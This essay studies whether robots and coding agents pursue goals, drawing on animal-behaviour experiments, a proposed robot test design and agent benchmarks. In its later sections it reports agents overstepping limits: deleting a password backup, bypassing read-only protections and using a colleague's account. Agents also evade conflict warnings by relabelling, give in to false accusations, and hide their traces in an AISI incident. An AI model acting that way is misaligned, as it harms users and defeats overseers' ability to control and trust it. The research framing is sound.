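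Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce this effect, so the examples don't show how common it is. The effect also depends on the training method. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), another kind of agent kept learning in levels where the coin had moved. It received no information about reward in those levels, but it learned to go for the coin.

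### Goals and confusion

A drawback of unfamiliar settings is that a policy may behave oddly in them just because it is confused. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner competently and lost points, as though its goal were to follow. But when they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which doesn't suggest any goal.

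The agent-or-device calculation from an earlier section can sometimes distinguish these cases. Langosco and colleagues applied it to a small gridworld. The calculation gave a 99.99% probability of being an agent to a policy that kept going to the goal's old location, compared with about 7% for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved.

Other cases are less clear, including CoinRun. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) looked at which features of the image a CoinRun network responded to. One feature seemed to detect coins when the coin was always at the end of the level, but no feature seemed to detect the coin independently of its surroundings when it moved. The agent may therefore have ignored the coin partly because it did not recognise it. In a comment on the post, Jacob Hilton notes that this network had trained on a slightly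 different version of the game, which could also have affected what it recognised. He still thinks the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

Behavior caused by ambiguous instructions can also look like evidence of a goal. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a test in which a language model had resisted shutdown, and found that the resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that allowing shutdown took priority.

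We can account for confusion when we calculate the odds. In the book test, suppose that a policy with the goal of restoring things would often fail to recognise such a strange arrangement, so it would restore the book in only 20% of episodes rather than 60%. If the odds start at 1 to 4, a restoration then makes them even instead of 3 to 1, and a failure to restore the book hardly changes them, to about 1 to 4.75. The more unusual a test is, the less we learn from a failure, unless we also know that the robot can recognise the objects and make the movements. One way to check is to ask it to put the book there.

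### The argument about anecdotes

In 2025, researchers began to argue about similar problems in work on "scheming", where an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

Those projects produced wonderful anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. But the researchers mostly recorded the most impressive signs and did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could use language, eventually recorded and counted everything Nim signed. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging repeatedly for an orange. Funding for the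 field collapsed after he published these results.

Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming also relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in language that assumes the models have intentions. One of their examples is the story that GPT-4 deceived a TaskRabbit worker into solving a CAPTCHA. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. In another example, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did, which is what we would expect of any model that follows instructions.

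These criticisms apply at least as strongly to robots that put things back, because robotics companies often don't report how often a behaviour occurred. Papers on scheming usually do, even if their discussion concentrates on a few striking examples.

Defenders of anecdotes argue that a single case can show what a system is capable of. Summerfield and colleagues agree, but they distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. If a tennis player calls a ball out when it was in, we need to see whether it keeps happening before we can tell cheating from a mistake. A single case can also refute a universal claim. If a company says its robot never touches anything it wasn't told to touch, one clip of the robot rearranging blocks without being told to disproves this, whatever the reason for the behaviour.

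Another reply is that AI improves so quickly that careful studies arrive too late. Summerfield and colleagues accept that early publication is sometimes justified, but think the field favours speed too much.

The disagreement about language is harder to settle. Smith and colleagues point out that strategic deception means trying to make someone believe something false, so we can't define it without mentioning beliefs and aims. Similarly, we can't state the hypothesis that a robot has a goal without using the word "goal" or something like it. Such words are harmless in a hypothesis, but they can mislead in a description of the data. For example, "the robot tried to restore the table" assumes an explanation that "the robot placed the paper on the bowl in 12 of 40 runs" leaves open.

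Summerfield and colleagues also cite the principle of parsimony that we should not attribute behaviour to complex thought if a simpler explanation would do. This principle works well against inferring complex thought from a single clip, but it is less decisive when a robot's corrections are varied enough to meet the unity condition described earlier.

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) try to make the required standard of evidence more precise by separating claims about what a model does, what effects this has, and why the model does it. An experiment that counts how often a robot returns objects can support the first kind of claim. To say that the robot returns them because of a goal, researchers would need to intervene, for example by changing the incentives or the network, and test other explanations.

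Their own experiments show why even simple counts need care. When they rescored existing language-model answers with different automated judges and cut-off points, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A robot's restoration rate could vary in the same way, depending on how close the paper must be to its original position to count as restored. In another experiment, they trained a model on harmless but unpopular opinions about aesthetics, and 5.88% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. Researchers who found a similar rate after training on harmful material would need to subtract a baseline like this one before attributing the misalignment to that material.

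Some researchers worry that such standards would delay action on serious risks. Gupta and colleagues reply that weak evidence can justify precautions, such as monitoring, as long as nobody presents it as strong. For example, if there is a one in five chance that a household robot will put back whatever its owner moves, the owner has good reason not to leave it alone with a half-finished jigsaw puzzle, even though the robot probably has no such goal.

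## Experiments that tell goals from habits

An experimenter can investigate why an animal does something by changing one feature of its situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Biologists and psychologists have done this since the nineteenth century, and several of their best-known experiments involve an animal or a child putting something back where it belongs. The same designs would work for the robot that returned the paper to the bowl.

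### A goose without an egg

When a greylag goose sees an egg outside her nest, she stretches out her neck, hooks her bill over the egg and pulls it back towards her. The egg tends to roll off to one side, so she moves her bill from side to side to keep it on course. The ethologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen analysed this behaviour in *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938). If someone takes the egg away halfway through, the goose still draws her head all the way back.

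The goose keeps pulling after the egg is taken away, so it doesn't need to feel the egg to continue. Its steering, however, depends on how the egg rolls. Biologists therefore divided the behaviour into a fixed part, the pull, which runs to the end once it has started, and a part that responds to feedback, the steering.

Carrying on for a while after the object has gone doesn't show that a goal is absent, so the goose may still be trying to get an egg into the nest. In *Fixed Action Pattern*, an online demonstration of ideas from a 2002 paper by R. S. Marken, a person uses a mouse to keep a cursor on a target until the mouse stops controlling the cursor. For some time afterwards, the person keeps making the movements that would have kept the cursor on target. A simulated controller designed to keep it there does the same, and both have a goal.

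Other observations of geese are mixed. If the egg rolls away, the goose goes back to the nest, sees the egg still outside and repeats the whole movement, so over several attempts her behaviour does depend on the result. But geese also retrieve golf balls and doorknobs, and they choose a volleyball over an egg, so if they have a goal, it is cruder than getting their own egg back.

Even the part that looks fixed may vary. Pellis, Gray and Cade (2009), in *The Judder of the Cricket*, point out that a goose has to hold her neck and body differently for a near egg than for a far one. They recommend first finding out what an animal keeps constant, then checking whether everything else varies to keep it constant. They tried this with male crickets, which rock rapidly back and forth when they confront each other. On a floor sloped 30 degrees, the crickets changed their posture but kept their bodies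 parallel to the floor, and most features of the rocking, such as its distance and speed, stayed the same.

Snatching the paper from a robot would be as hard to interpret as taking the egg from the goose. According to Generalist, GEN-1.5 produces 100 movement commands per second. If it committed to half a second of movement at a time, the arm could carry out up to 50 commands before a new image had any effect, whatever the reason for the movement. Whether the robot then went after the paper would be more informative. Sliding the bowl, as in the earlier feedback example, would also follow the advice of Pellis and colleagues, because it would show whether the robot keeps the paper's position constant relative to the bowl or to the table.

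### The wasp that checks her nest

A digger wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside, then comes out and drags it in. In 1879, the French naturalist Henri Fabre reported moving the cricket a few inches away while the wasp was inside. She brought it back to the entrance, but went inside again before dragging it in. Fabre did this forty times with the same wasp, and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

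The wasp corrects an unwanted change each time she brings the cricket back. But the forty visits suggest a routine that restarts whenever a cricket is at the entrance, since a wasp that remembered just checking the burrow could skip the visit. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as an example of behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its sources and found that the popular version leaves out most of the results. In another colony, Fabre himself saw wasps of the same species drag the cricket straight in after two or three trials. The entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a wasp on three days, and she did the same after four, four and seven repeats.

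Jane Brockmann published the most systematic of these tests in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps, up to 15 times each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. At the end of the full series, Brockmann put the prey exactly where the wasp had left it, and the wasp always dragged it in, so the wasps that kept repeating the visit had not lost interest in stocking their nests.

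The repeated visit may also serve a purpose. Keijzer describes work by Walter Teschner, who noticed in the 1950s that some wasps use the visit to turn round, so that they can come out head first and grab the prey. Teschner also watched a wasp on a steep slope whose caterpillar got away from her six times. On the seventh attempt, she held it by the middle, dragged it above the hole and braked it with her legs while she turned. This is better evidence of a goal than breaking out of the loop, because she found a new way to get the same result.

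Seeing only Fabre's most stubborn wasp would have given someone the wrong idea about wasps in general, and a video of one robot could mislead people in the same way. Robots do have one advantage as experimental subjects, because a robot with fixed parameters starts every run afresh once its memory is cleared, while a wasp may learn from each trial.

### Rats that no longer want the food

In an outcome devaluation experiment, researchers make a result worthless and check whether the behaviour that produced it stops. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then gave some of the rats pellets away from the lever, followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After a few pairings, these rats ate fewer pellets. The other rats also ate pellets and became ill, but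 at separate times.

When the rats had access to the lever again, those that had learned to avoid the pellets pressed it less than the others. The comparison group had been ill too, so the difference can't be explained by illness making the rats less active.

The experimenters also supplied no pellets during this test. If they had, the rats might have learned to stop pressing because each press produced something unpleasant. Without pellets, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing produces pellets, and that pellets are bad. A pure habit, in which the sight of the lever triggers a press, contains no information about pellets, so it should continue at the usual rate.

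After enough training, rats can press a lever out of habit, regardless of the food's value. López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite a 1982 experiment that supports this effect of long training, but also a later study against it. The type of training also seems to matter. Rats tend to stay sensitive to the food's value when pressing faster earns more food, and to form habits when the rate of pressing makes little difference to how much they earn.

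A rat pressing a lever for food looks the same whether the action is goal-directed or habitual, and the same rat may change from one to the other. This is a reason not to ask whether robots in general have goals. Two models could return the paper for different reasons, and so could one model at different stages of its training.

### Infants who help only when someone needs it

Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, tested 24 infants aged 18 months on ten tasks, each with a version in which an adult had trouble and a control version in which the adult did not. In one task, the adult accidentally dropped a marker on the floor and reached for it without success. In the control version, the adult threw the marker on the floor on purpose. Each infant did five tasks with the problem and five without, so 12 infants saw each version of each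 task.

The infants handed back the marker significantly more often when the adult had dropped it by accident. They also helped more in the problem version of five other tasks. For example, they put a book on top of a stack after it had slipped off, but not when the adult seemed happy to have it beside the stack. They opened a cabinet for an adult who was trying to put magazines into it, but not for one who bumped into the doors while lifting the magazines on top.

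Warneken and Tomasello designed the control versions to rule out the possibility that infants only wanted "to reinstate the original situation" or see the adult repeat the action. An infant who just liked picking things up would have returned the marker in the control version too. Earlier studies had found that young children readily join in chores such as cleaning up, but without a control nobody could tell whether the children were helping or enjoying the activity for its own sake, and reports of robots that tidy up have the same problem.

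The infants had 30 seconds to respond in the problem versions but 20 in the controls. The extra time probably made little difference, because 84% of the helping happened in the first ten seconds. During those ten seconds, the adult looked only at the object, so the infants were not responding to eye contact or to a complaint such as "My marker!"

The controls do not rule out a learned reaction to someone reaching for something. Three young chimpanzees in the same study fetched objects in 5, 10 and 9 out of 13 trials when a person was reaching for the object, compared with 0, 3 and 0 when the person was not, but they did not reliably help with other kinds of problem. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that reaching makes a person's goal easier to understand. A habit of giving things to people who hold out their arms would also explain the results, especially as people had previously rewarded these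 chimpanzees for handing over objects they already held. Such a habit explains less of what the infants did, because they helped with all four kinds of problem in the study.

### The same experiment with a bowl

These designs suggest a way to find out why a robot returns the paper. In the standard runs, the paper starts on the bowl, and the robot takes it off and puts the block in. The experimenters then make one change at a time.

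If the paper starts beside the bowl, a robot that restores the earlier arrangement should leave the paper there, while one that aims for a covered bowl should put the paper over the bowl.

**Someone else removes the paper** covering the bowl before the robot reaches it. As in the infant study, the person does this on purpose in some runs and by accident in others, and the paper always ends up in the same place. If the robot puts the paper back only after accidents, its policy is responding to what the person seemed to want, or at least to how the removal looked.

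**The experimenters block the robot's usual way of replacing the paper.** They first note which method it normally uses, then put a transparent panel in the way or give its usual hand something to hold. Generalist reports that GEN-1.5 can brush a block with either hand after seeing demonstrations that used only one. Switching hands alone would therefore be weak evidence of a goal, so the experimenters should use several obstacles.

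**The user says that the bowl should stay open.** This is the closest equivalent to making the rats' pellets worthless, but it is imperfect because telling a robot something may not change what its policy aims for. A robot that covers the bowl anyway might have a habit or a goal that instructions do not affect.

The robot puts the block in the bowl only after the model's memory no longer holds any image of the bowl covered, as it was at the start, or of the paper coming off.

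The table gives the predictions for five versions of the explanations, assuming that the user's wishes override any goal and that habits and reflexes do not include a way around the obstacles.

| Explanation | Paper starts beside the bowl | Someone else removes it | Usual way blocked | User wants the bowl open | Starting view gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal of restoring the earlier arrangement | Leaves it | Covers the bowl | Finds another way | Leaves it open | Covers less often |
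| Goal of a covered bowl | Covers the bowl | Covers the bowl | Finds another way | Leaves it open | Covers as usual |
| Copied reaction to a full, open container | Covers the bowl | Covers the bowl | Gets stuck | Covers the bowl | Covers as usual |
| Copied sequence of opening, filling and closing | Leaves it | Leaves it | Gets stuck | Covers the bowl | Covers less often |
| Reflex that training rewarded for undoing the robot's own changes | Leaves it | Leaves it | Gets stuck | Covers the bowl | Covers less often |

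The row for a goal of restoring the earlier arrangement differs from every other row when read as a whole, but no single column identifies that goal. The last two rows are identical, so this experiment could not tell a copied sequence from a rewarded reflex. To tell them apart, we would need to know how the developers trained the model.

Real policies may also match no single row exactly. For example, a model could have learned to open and close containers by copying so many people that it also picked up several ways around an obstacle. It would then look goal-directed in the blocked runs, and the experimenters would have to try more unusual obstacles.

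### Why restoration requires memory

A policy can only use information in its inputs and parameters. The parameters may contain a lot about how bowls usually look, but not how this bowl looked a minute ago. If the inputs no longer contain that either, the policy can aim for a typical arrangement but not for the earlier one.

Let $w$ be everything in the model's 30-second window. Suppose that run A began with the paper on the bowl and run B began with the paper beside it, but that the last 30 seconds of both runs look exactly the same. Then $w_A = w_B$, and for every action $a$

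$$\pi(a \mid w_A) = \pi(a \mid w_B)$$

If the policy covers the bowl with probability $q$ in one run, it must do so with probability $q$ in the other. Covering the bowl restores the earlier arrangement in run A, and leaving it open does so in run B. With equal numbers of both kinds of run, the share in which the robot restores the earlier arrangement is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

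This is 50% for any $q$, so neither better training nor a larger network can improve it. A policy that still has the starting view could in principle get every run right.

A robot without this memory can still put things back where they were by aiming for their usual place, as the laundry robot may have done with the extra shirt.

The experimenters need to be careful about when the model's memory runs out. Suppose the robot lifts the paper off between the fifth and eighth seconds of a run. After 31 seconds, the model has lost its first images of the covered bowl, but it still has images of its hand removing the paper, which reveal that the bowl was covered. The last of these leaves the model's memory at 38 seconds. One solution is to stop the arms for 45 seconds after the paper comes off, while the cameras keep recording, and only then let the robot put the block in.

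The scene can also preserve information the model has lost. The paper may have a crease from the rim of the bowl, or the arm may have stopped in a position it reaches only after removing a cover. During the pause, the experimenters should put a flat sheet in a marked place and return the arms to a standard position. They should also avoid instructions that mention a "covered bowl". The argument holds only if the model stores no information outside the window, which the experimenters would have to confirm with its developers.

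The pause could disrupt the robot's behaviour. To check this, the experimenters can repeat the pause in other runs, but put five seconds of the starting view back into the window before the robot continues. GEN-1.5 seems well suited to this, because Generalist already inserts demonstrations of 3 to 12 seconds into the window, and the model can use them despite the sudden jump in time. (A 12-second demonstration leaves only 18 seconds of memory for the robot's own observations.) If the robot covers the bowl more often in the runs that restore the starting view, information about the earlier arrangement affects what it does.

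This still would not prove that the policy has a goal. The policy might copy the inserted images as a demonstration. The images might also trigger a learned habit of closing whatever it has opened, since that habit also depends on evidence that it opened something. A still view of the covered bowl, without the moment when the paper comes off, would help with both problems because it shows no movement to copy and no opening to complete.

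### How many runs, and compared with what

Each change needs a comparison that differs from it in as little as possible.

| Condition | Comparison | What the comparison helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Paper starts beside the bowl | Standard runs | A tendency to cover any open bowl |
| A person removes the paper on purpose | A person knocks it off by accident | A reaction to loose paper, whatever the person seemed to want |
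| Usual way blocked | Same obstacle, but the user asks the robot to cover the bowl | A lack of the necessary skill |
| User says the bowl should stay open | User says something irrelevant, such as that the bowl is blue | An effect of any extra sentence |
| Starting view gone | Same pause, with the starting view put back | An effect of the pause |
| Starting view gone | Same pause, but the paper was beside the bowl from the start | Creases and other clues in the scene |

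This makes 11 groups of runs. To work out how large each group should be, suppose the robot covers the bowl in 60% of runs under one condition ($p_1$) and 30% under another ($p_2$). A standard approximation for the number of runs per group is

$$n \approx (z_1 + z_2)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = (2.58 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.45}{0.09} \approx 58$$

Setting $z_1 = 2.58$ limits the risk of a false alarm to 1% per comparison, stricter than the usual 5% because there are several comparisons. Setting $z_2 = 0.84$ gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. So about 60 runs per group would be enough, or 660 in total.

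The robot won't put the block in the bowl every time. Generalist reports 66.5% success on one new task after a single training step on one minute of demonstrations. At that rate, 660 usable runs would require about 1,000 attempts. If each attempt took two minutes, including resetting the table, the experiment would need about 33 hours of robot time, which is feasible for a company or university laboratory.

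These figures depend on the robot covering the bowl fairly often in the standard runs, and "sometimes" could mean much less than 60%. If the true rates were 10% and 5%, the same formula would require more than 600 runs per group. The experimenters should therefore measure the standard rate first.

Experimenters should also decide in advance what counts as covering the bowl, run the conditions in random order, and have the results scored by people who see only a photograph of the final arrangement. To estimate how often paper lands on the bowl by luck, the scorers can mark a circle the size of the bowl elsewhere on the table, just as far from where the robot puts the paper down, and count how often the paper ends up there. Because wasps of the same species differed so much, fine-tuning six copies of the model separately and giving each copy ten runs per group would be better than giving one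 copy all 60 runs.

### What a null result would mean

In four of the ten tasks in Warneken and Tomasello's study, infants performed the helpful action no more often in the problem version than in the control version. This doesn't show that they were unwilling to help, since they may not have understood what the adult was trying to do. A robot's failure to help can be ambiguous in the same way.

If the robot gets stuck when its usual path is blocked, the result is evidence against a goal only if the robot can get around the same obstacle when a user asks it to cover the bowl. Similarly, if it covers the bowl after hearing that the bowl should stay open, the experimenters need to know whether it can follow such a sentence. They could test this by asking it to put a sheet of paper anywhere except on the bowl.

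If putting the starting view back makes no difference, that would be evidence against a goal of restoring the earlier arrangement. The result would fit either a goal of having the bowl covered or a copied reaction to open containers. It would also fit a model that makes little use of older images for any purpose. A separate memory test could check this last possibility. For example, someone could hide a block under one of two identical cups and have the robot find it 20 seconds later.

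Chance can also hide a real difference between the groups. If the robot covers the bowl in 30 of 60 runs in both groups, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −18 to +18 percentage points. This result makes a true fall from 60% to 30% unlikely, but it is quite compatible with a fall from 55% to 45%.

Finally, the robot might never return the paper in 60 standard runs. The true rate of returns would then probably be below 5%, and we could learn little from the other conditions about why the robot ever returned it.

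## Corrections made by software agents

Software agents are much easier to experiment on than robots. A software agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling online services. The program around it can log every change. An experimenter can save the state of the computer just before a correction, start the agent from that point a hundred times without resetting anything by hand, and change one detail in half of the runs. Agents also write down reasons for what they do, which gives experimenters evidence they can't get from a robot arm.

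Software agents make other parts of the problem harder. There is little hope of showing that a correction was absent from a language model's training data, because the model has learned from huge amounts of text in which people fix, revert and clean things up. It is also often unclear whether anyone asked for the correction. Someone who tells an agent to tidy a folder wants it to delete some files and keep others, but usually doesn't say which.

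### Limits that nobody states

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often coding agents go beyond a harmless request in *Overeager Coding Agents*. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to clean up a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of some passwords. Three of the four agents in this example also deleted the backup. An old backup looks like clutter, so an agent that aims for a typical tidy folder will probably delete it.

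They built a tool called Overeager-Gen to generate and check scenarios like this one, and their benchmark, Overeager-Bench, contains 500 of them. They kept a scenario only if a scripted cautious agent set off fewer alarms in it than a scripted reckless one. They ran a separate set of 76 scenarios twice in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can also run other companies' models. The two runs used identical prompts, except that one included a short passage stating what the agent was allowed to do.

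| Model running in Claude Code | Overeager runs with the limits stated | Overeager runs without the passage |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that when a passage in the prompt spells out the limits, agents stop inferring them and match the wording instead. Their experiment shows that the passage matters but not why it does. A careful human contractor would also make fewer mistakes with a list of permitted files, because the list gives them information they lacked. Without the passage, GLM-4.6 still stayed within the limits in 63 of 76 scenarios. A better test would give the agent a fact from which the limits follow, such as "we still need the old passwords", without naming any file. An agent that can infer limits should then leave the backup alone.

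The size of the effect also depends on the scenarios. In the main benchmark, where the files, distractions and prompt style vary too, the clarity of the limits changed GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points.

Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, followed this up with 10,000 runs of four agent programs, each with five models. The agents were overeager in 19.51% of runs. The choice of program accounted for 56% of the explained variation, the choice of model for 21%, and particular combinations of the two for the rest. The software steered its tests towards situations where the agent had already overreached, so these figures don't show how often agents overreach in ordinary use.

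OpenHands, an agent program, was overeager in 1.1% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the first study and 42.8% in the second. Scoring may explain part of the gap, since the second study also counts a run as overeager if it ends with an unrequested file added or deleted. Like other final-state checks, this rule can't distinguish an agent that deleted its own scratch file from one that never created any.

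Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tried to make the situations more natural. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a language model play both the user and the computer from there. They tested three models in three situations across all 100 sessions, for a total of 900 audits. A judge model rated the continuations almost exactly as realistic as the original sessions.

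In one test, the agent had to edit a file but got a read-only error. The models tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. An agent could reasonably take such an error for a fault, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then made no attempts to get around the protection, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13 sessions.

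The agents' later actions are more relevant to restoration. In one session, Terra removed a file's protection, made its edit, and carried on for about sixty messages without restoring the protection, which would have taken one short command. In another, DeepSeek V4 Pro found that the user's login no longer worked. It switched to a colleague's account, submitted the user's code for review, and then switched back.

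Switching back counts as restoration, because the agent had already submitted the code. The model may have copied this from scripts that switch accounts and then switch back. The agent also left the more serious side effect, a public request under the colleague's name, in place. When the user objected, the agent used the colleague's account again to withdraw the request.

### Does correction depend on real damage?

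If an agent makes corrections to repair damage, it should make more corrections when something is damaged. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 real bug reports after applying the correct fix to the code. The agents changed the working code in 35% to 65% of cases. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports 60% to 90% in a smaller test of the same kind.

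Gloaguen and colleagues also tested two models on 150 cases in which the code was still broken because a weaker model had tried to fix it and failed. We can use both sets of results to calculate how much an edit reveals about the state of the code:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{edit} \mid \text{code still broken})}{P(\text{edit} \mid \text{code already fixed})}$$

| Model and instruction | Edited fixed code | Edited broken code | Likelihood ratio |
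|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 35.0% | 29.3% | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, told it may leave the code alone | 19.5% | 18.7% | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 39.5% | 22.7% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, told it may leave the code alone | 11.5% | 6.4% | 0.56 |

A ratio well above one would mean that an edit is good evidence of a real bug, but all four ratios are below one. Telling the agents they could leave the code alone reduced needless edits, but it reduced necessary ones by a similar proportion. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of bugs differ and a failed fix may look like a finished one. Still, these agents' edits clearly did not track whether the code worked.

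Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, studied what agents do when somebody blames correct work for a problem it didn't cause. In each of their 365 tasks, the work is already correct when the accusation arrives. The agent can find records that support the work, but it can't reach the system that holds the facts that would refute the accusation. The accuser doesn't say what to change, so the agent should leave the work as it is and ask for evidence. Software then replays later events, such as 60 attempts to connect to a website, to check whether everything still functions.

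All 14 models damaged correct work in some runs, at rates from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax-M2.7. Accusations did more harm on average when they came from someone in authority.

Mao and colleagues used only false accusations, so their results don't show whether agents respond differently to true ones. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) compared responses to true and false accusations using Google's Gemini models. A complaint without details lowered the agents' confidence equally whether their work was right or wrong.

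Agents can also do harm while correcting a real problem. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, examined recordings from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that agents operate by writing short programs. If a program fails at its third step, the first two steps have already taken effect, but the agent gets only an error message. It usually rewrites the program and runs the first two steps again.

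Trofimov and Novikov sampled 200 such failures and replayed them to compare the apps' databases before the failure, after it and at the end of the run. They found 143 confirmed partial executions with a clear outcome, and a harmful recovery followed 30 of these, or 21%. They then adjusted for the make-up of the archive, which contains 1,403 failures by models released before 2025 and 514 by newer ones. The sample had 100 from each group. Among the older models' failures, 61 were confirmed partial executions and 18 led to harm, compared with 82 and 12 for the newer models. The estimate for the whole archive is therefore

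$$\frac{1403 \times 0.18 + 514 \times 0.12}{1403 \times 0.61 + 514 \times 0.82} \approx 24.6\%$$

with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%. Most of these cases come from models that are now old or small, such as GPT-4o and gpt-oss-20b, so current agents may do better.

Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries repeated something that had already happened. Six made a wrong new change, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for, and four deleted the user's data. In three of those four cases, the agent emptied a shopping cart when it should have restored the cart to its original state. Carts typically start empty, but these had contained items before the run began.

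The agents almost never repaired this harm. Of the 51 harmful recoveries in the full sample, including those that followed unconfirmed partial executions, 49 still had a violation at the end of the run. Some of the harm may have been irreversible, and the agents may not have noticed it.

### Habit, deference or a false belief

A harmful correction has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have a habit of making changes whenever it sees something like a bug report. It may be deferring to the user, who seems to want a change. Or it may have the goal of working code and falsely believe the code is broken.

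Gloaguen and colleagues told agents to reproduce the bug before addressing it. If agents edited fixed code mainly because they believed the bug was still there, this instruction should have helped, because they would have discovered that the bug was gone. But the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 left fixed code alone barely changed, from 65.0% to 65.5%, and GPT-5.4 mini's rate fell from 60.5% to 47.5%. Some agents edited the code even after establishing that it already worked.

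The instruction that did help explicitly allowed an agent to leave the code alone if there was nothing to fix. With it, the two models correctly made no edit in 80.5% and 88.5% of cases. The instruction works a little like outcome devaluation, since it makes a patch worthless when the bug is gone. The improvement suggests that the models made many of the needless edits because they treated a patch as the expected result of any bug report. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning produced this tendency, because most of its coding tasks require a change.

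The false accusations provide better evidence of deference. When Claude Opus 5 damaged correct work, it had usually first cited evidence that the work was correct. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that there was no replacement certificate, then removed the existing one, which cut off secure connections to the site. A false belief about the error can't easily explain this, because removing the certificate would break those connections whatever had caused the error.

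However, deference can change what an agent believes. Bui had agents write down their main claims, evidence and confidence before they read the user's complaint. On one set of coding tasks, agents without this record broke correct work in 9% to 28% of reviews, compared with at most 0.23% for agents with it. Writing the same record after reading the complaint helped very little, even though the agents had the same test results. The complaint therefore seems to have affected how they judged the evidence. Telling an agent to stand firm is a poor remedy because it then also rejects valid corrections.

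Deference can't explain the AppWorld failures, because nobody complained. A false belief is a natural explanation for the repeated actions, since an agent that sees only an error may assume nothing happened. A habit of rerunning failed programs would produce the same repeats. Trofimov and Novikov ran a small follow-up in which software flagged some repeats of completed work as conflicts. In one version of the test, this happened three times, and the model got around the warning each time by giving the action a new label. This is weak evidence against a simple false belief, because the model may have taken the warning for a technical fault.

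We could distinguish these explanations more clearly by restarting one agent from the same saved state under different conditions. If false beliefs cause the duplicate orders, showing the agent the current contents of the shopping cart should prevent them. If deference causes the harmful edits, the agent should make fewer of them when an automatic test reports the problem than when a manager does.

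### Undoing as concealment

An agent may also undo its own actions to hide them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a possible case in July 2026 while testing several models' hacking abilities. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. When someone challenged it in public, it "edited its earlier activity to appear harmless".

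The agent probably did not edit its record to correct a mistake it had noticed, though the edited record alone could give that impression. It made the edit after the challenge, and it also considered continuing under a new identity, which makes little sense if it was trying to repair the harm. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting damage.

AISI says it can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. Outside researchers also disagree about what the incident means. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says the agents were asked to hack and did so. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators hadn't authorised. Under either interpretation,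 the agent could have hidden its traces to help it complete its assigned task.

Researchers can help distinguish concealment from repair by varying who can see what. An agent that wants to repair harm would likely remove it whether or not anyone has complained, while an agent that wants to hide harm would likely act mostly when somebody might look, and may change the record without fixing the damage. A check that covers only the files visible at the end of a run could give both agents a perfect score, and training on such a check could reward concealment.

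The switched account in Lim and Neo's study doesn't look like concealment, because the request remained public under the colleague's name. The case of Terra's unprotected file is less clear. The agent openly described each step, but it wrote that it would "restore owner write permission" when it was about to remove a protection. A user skimming the log would probably have thought the agent was repairing the file.

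### The agent's own explanation

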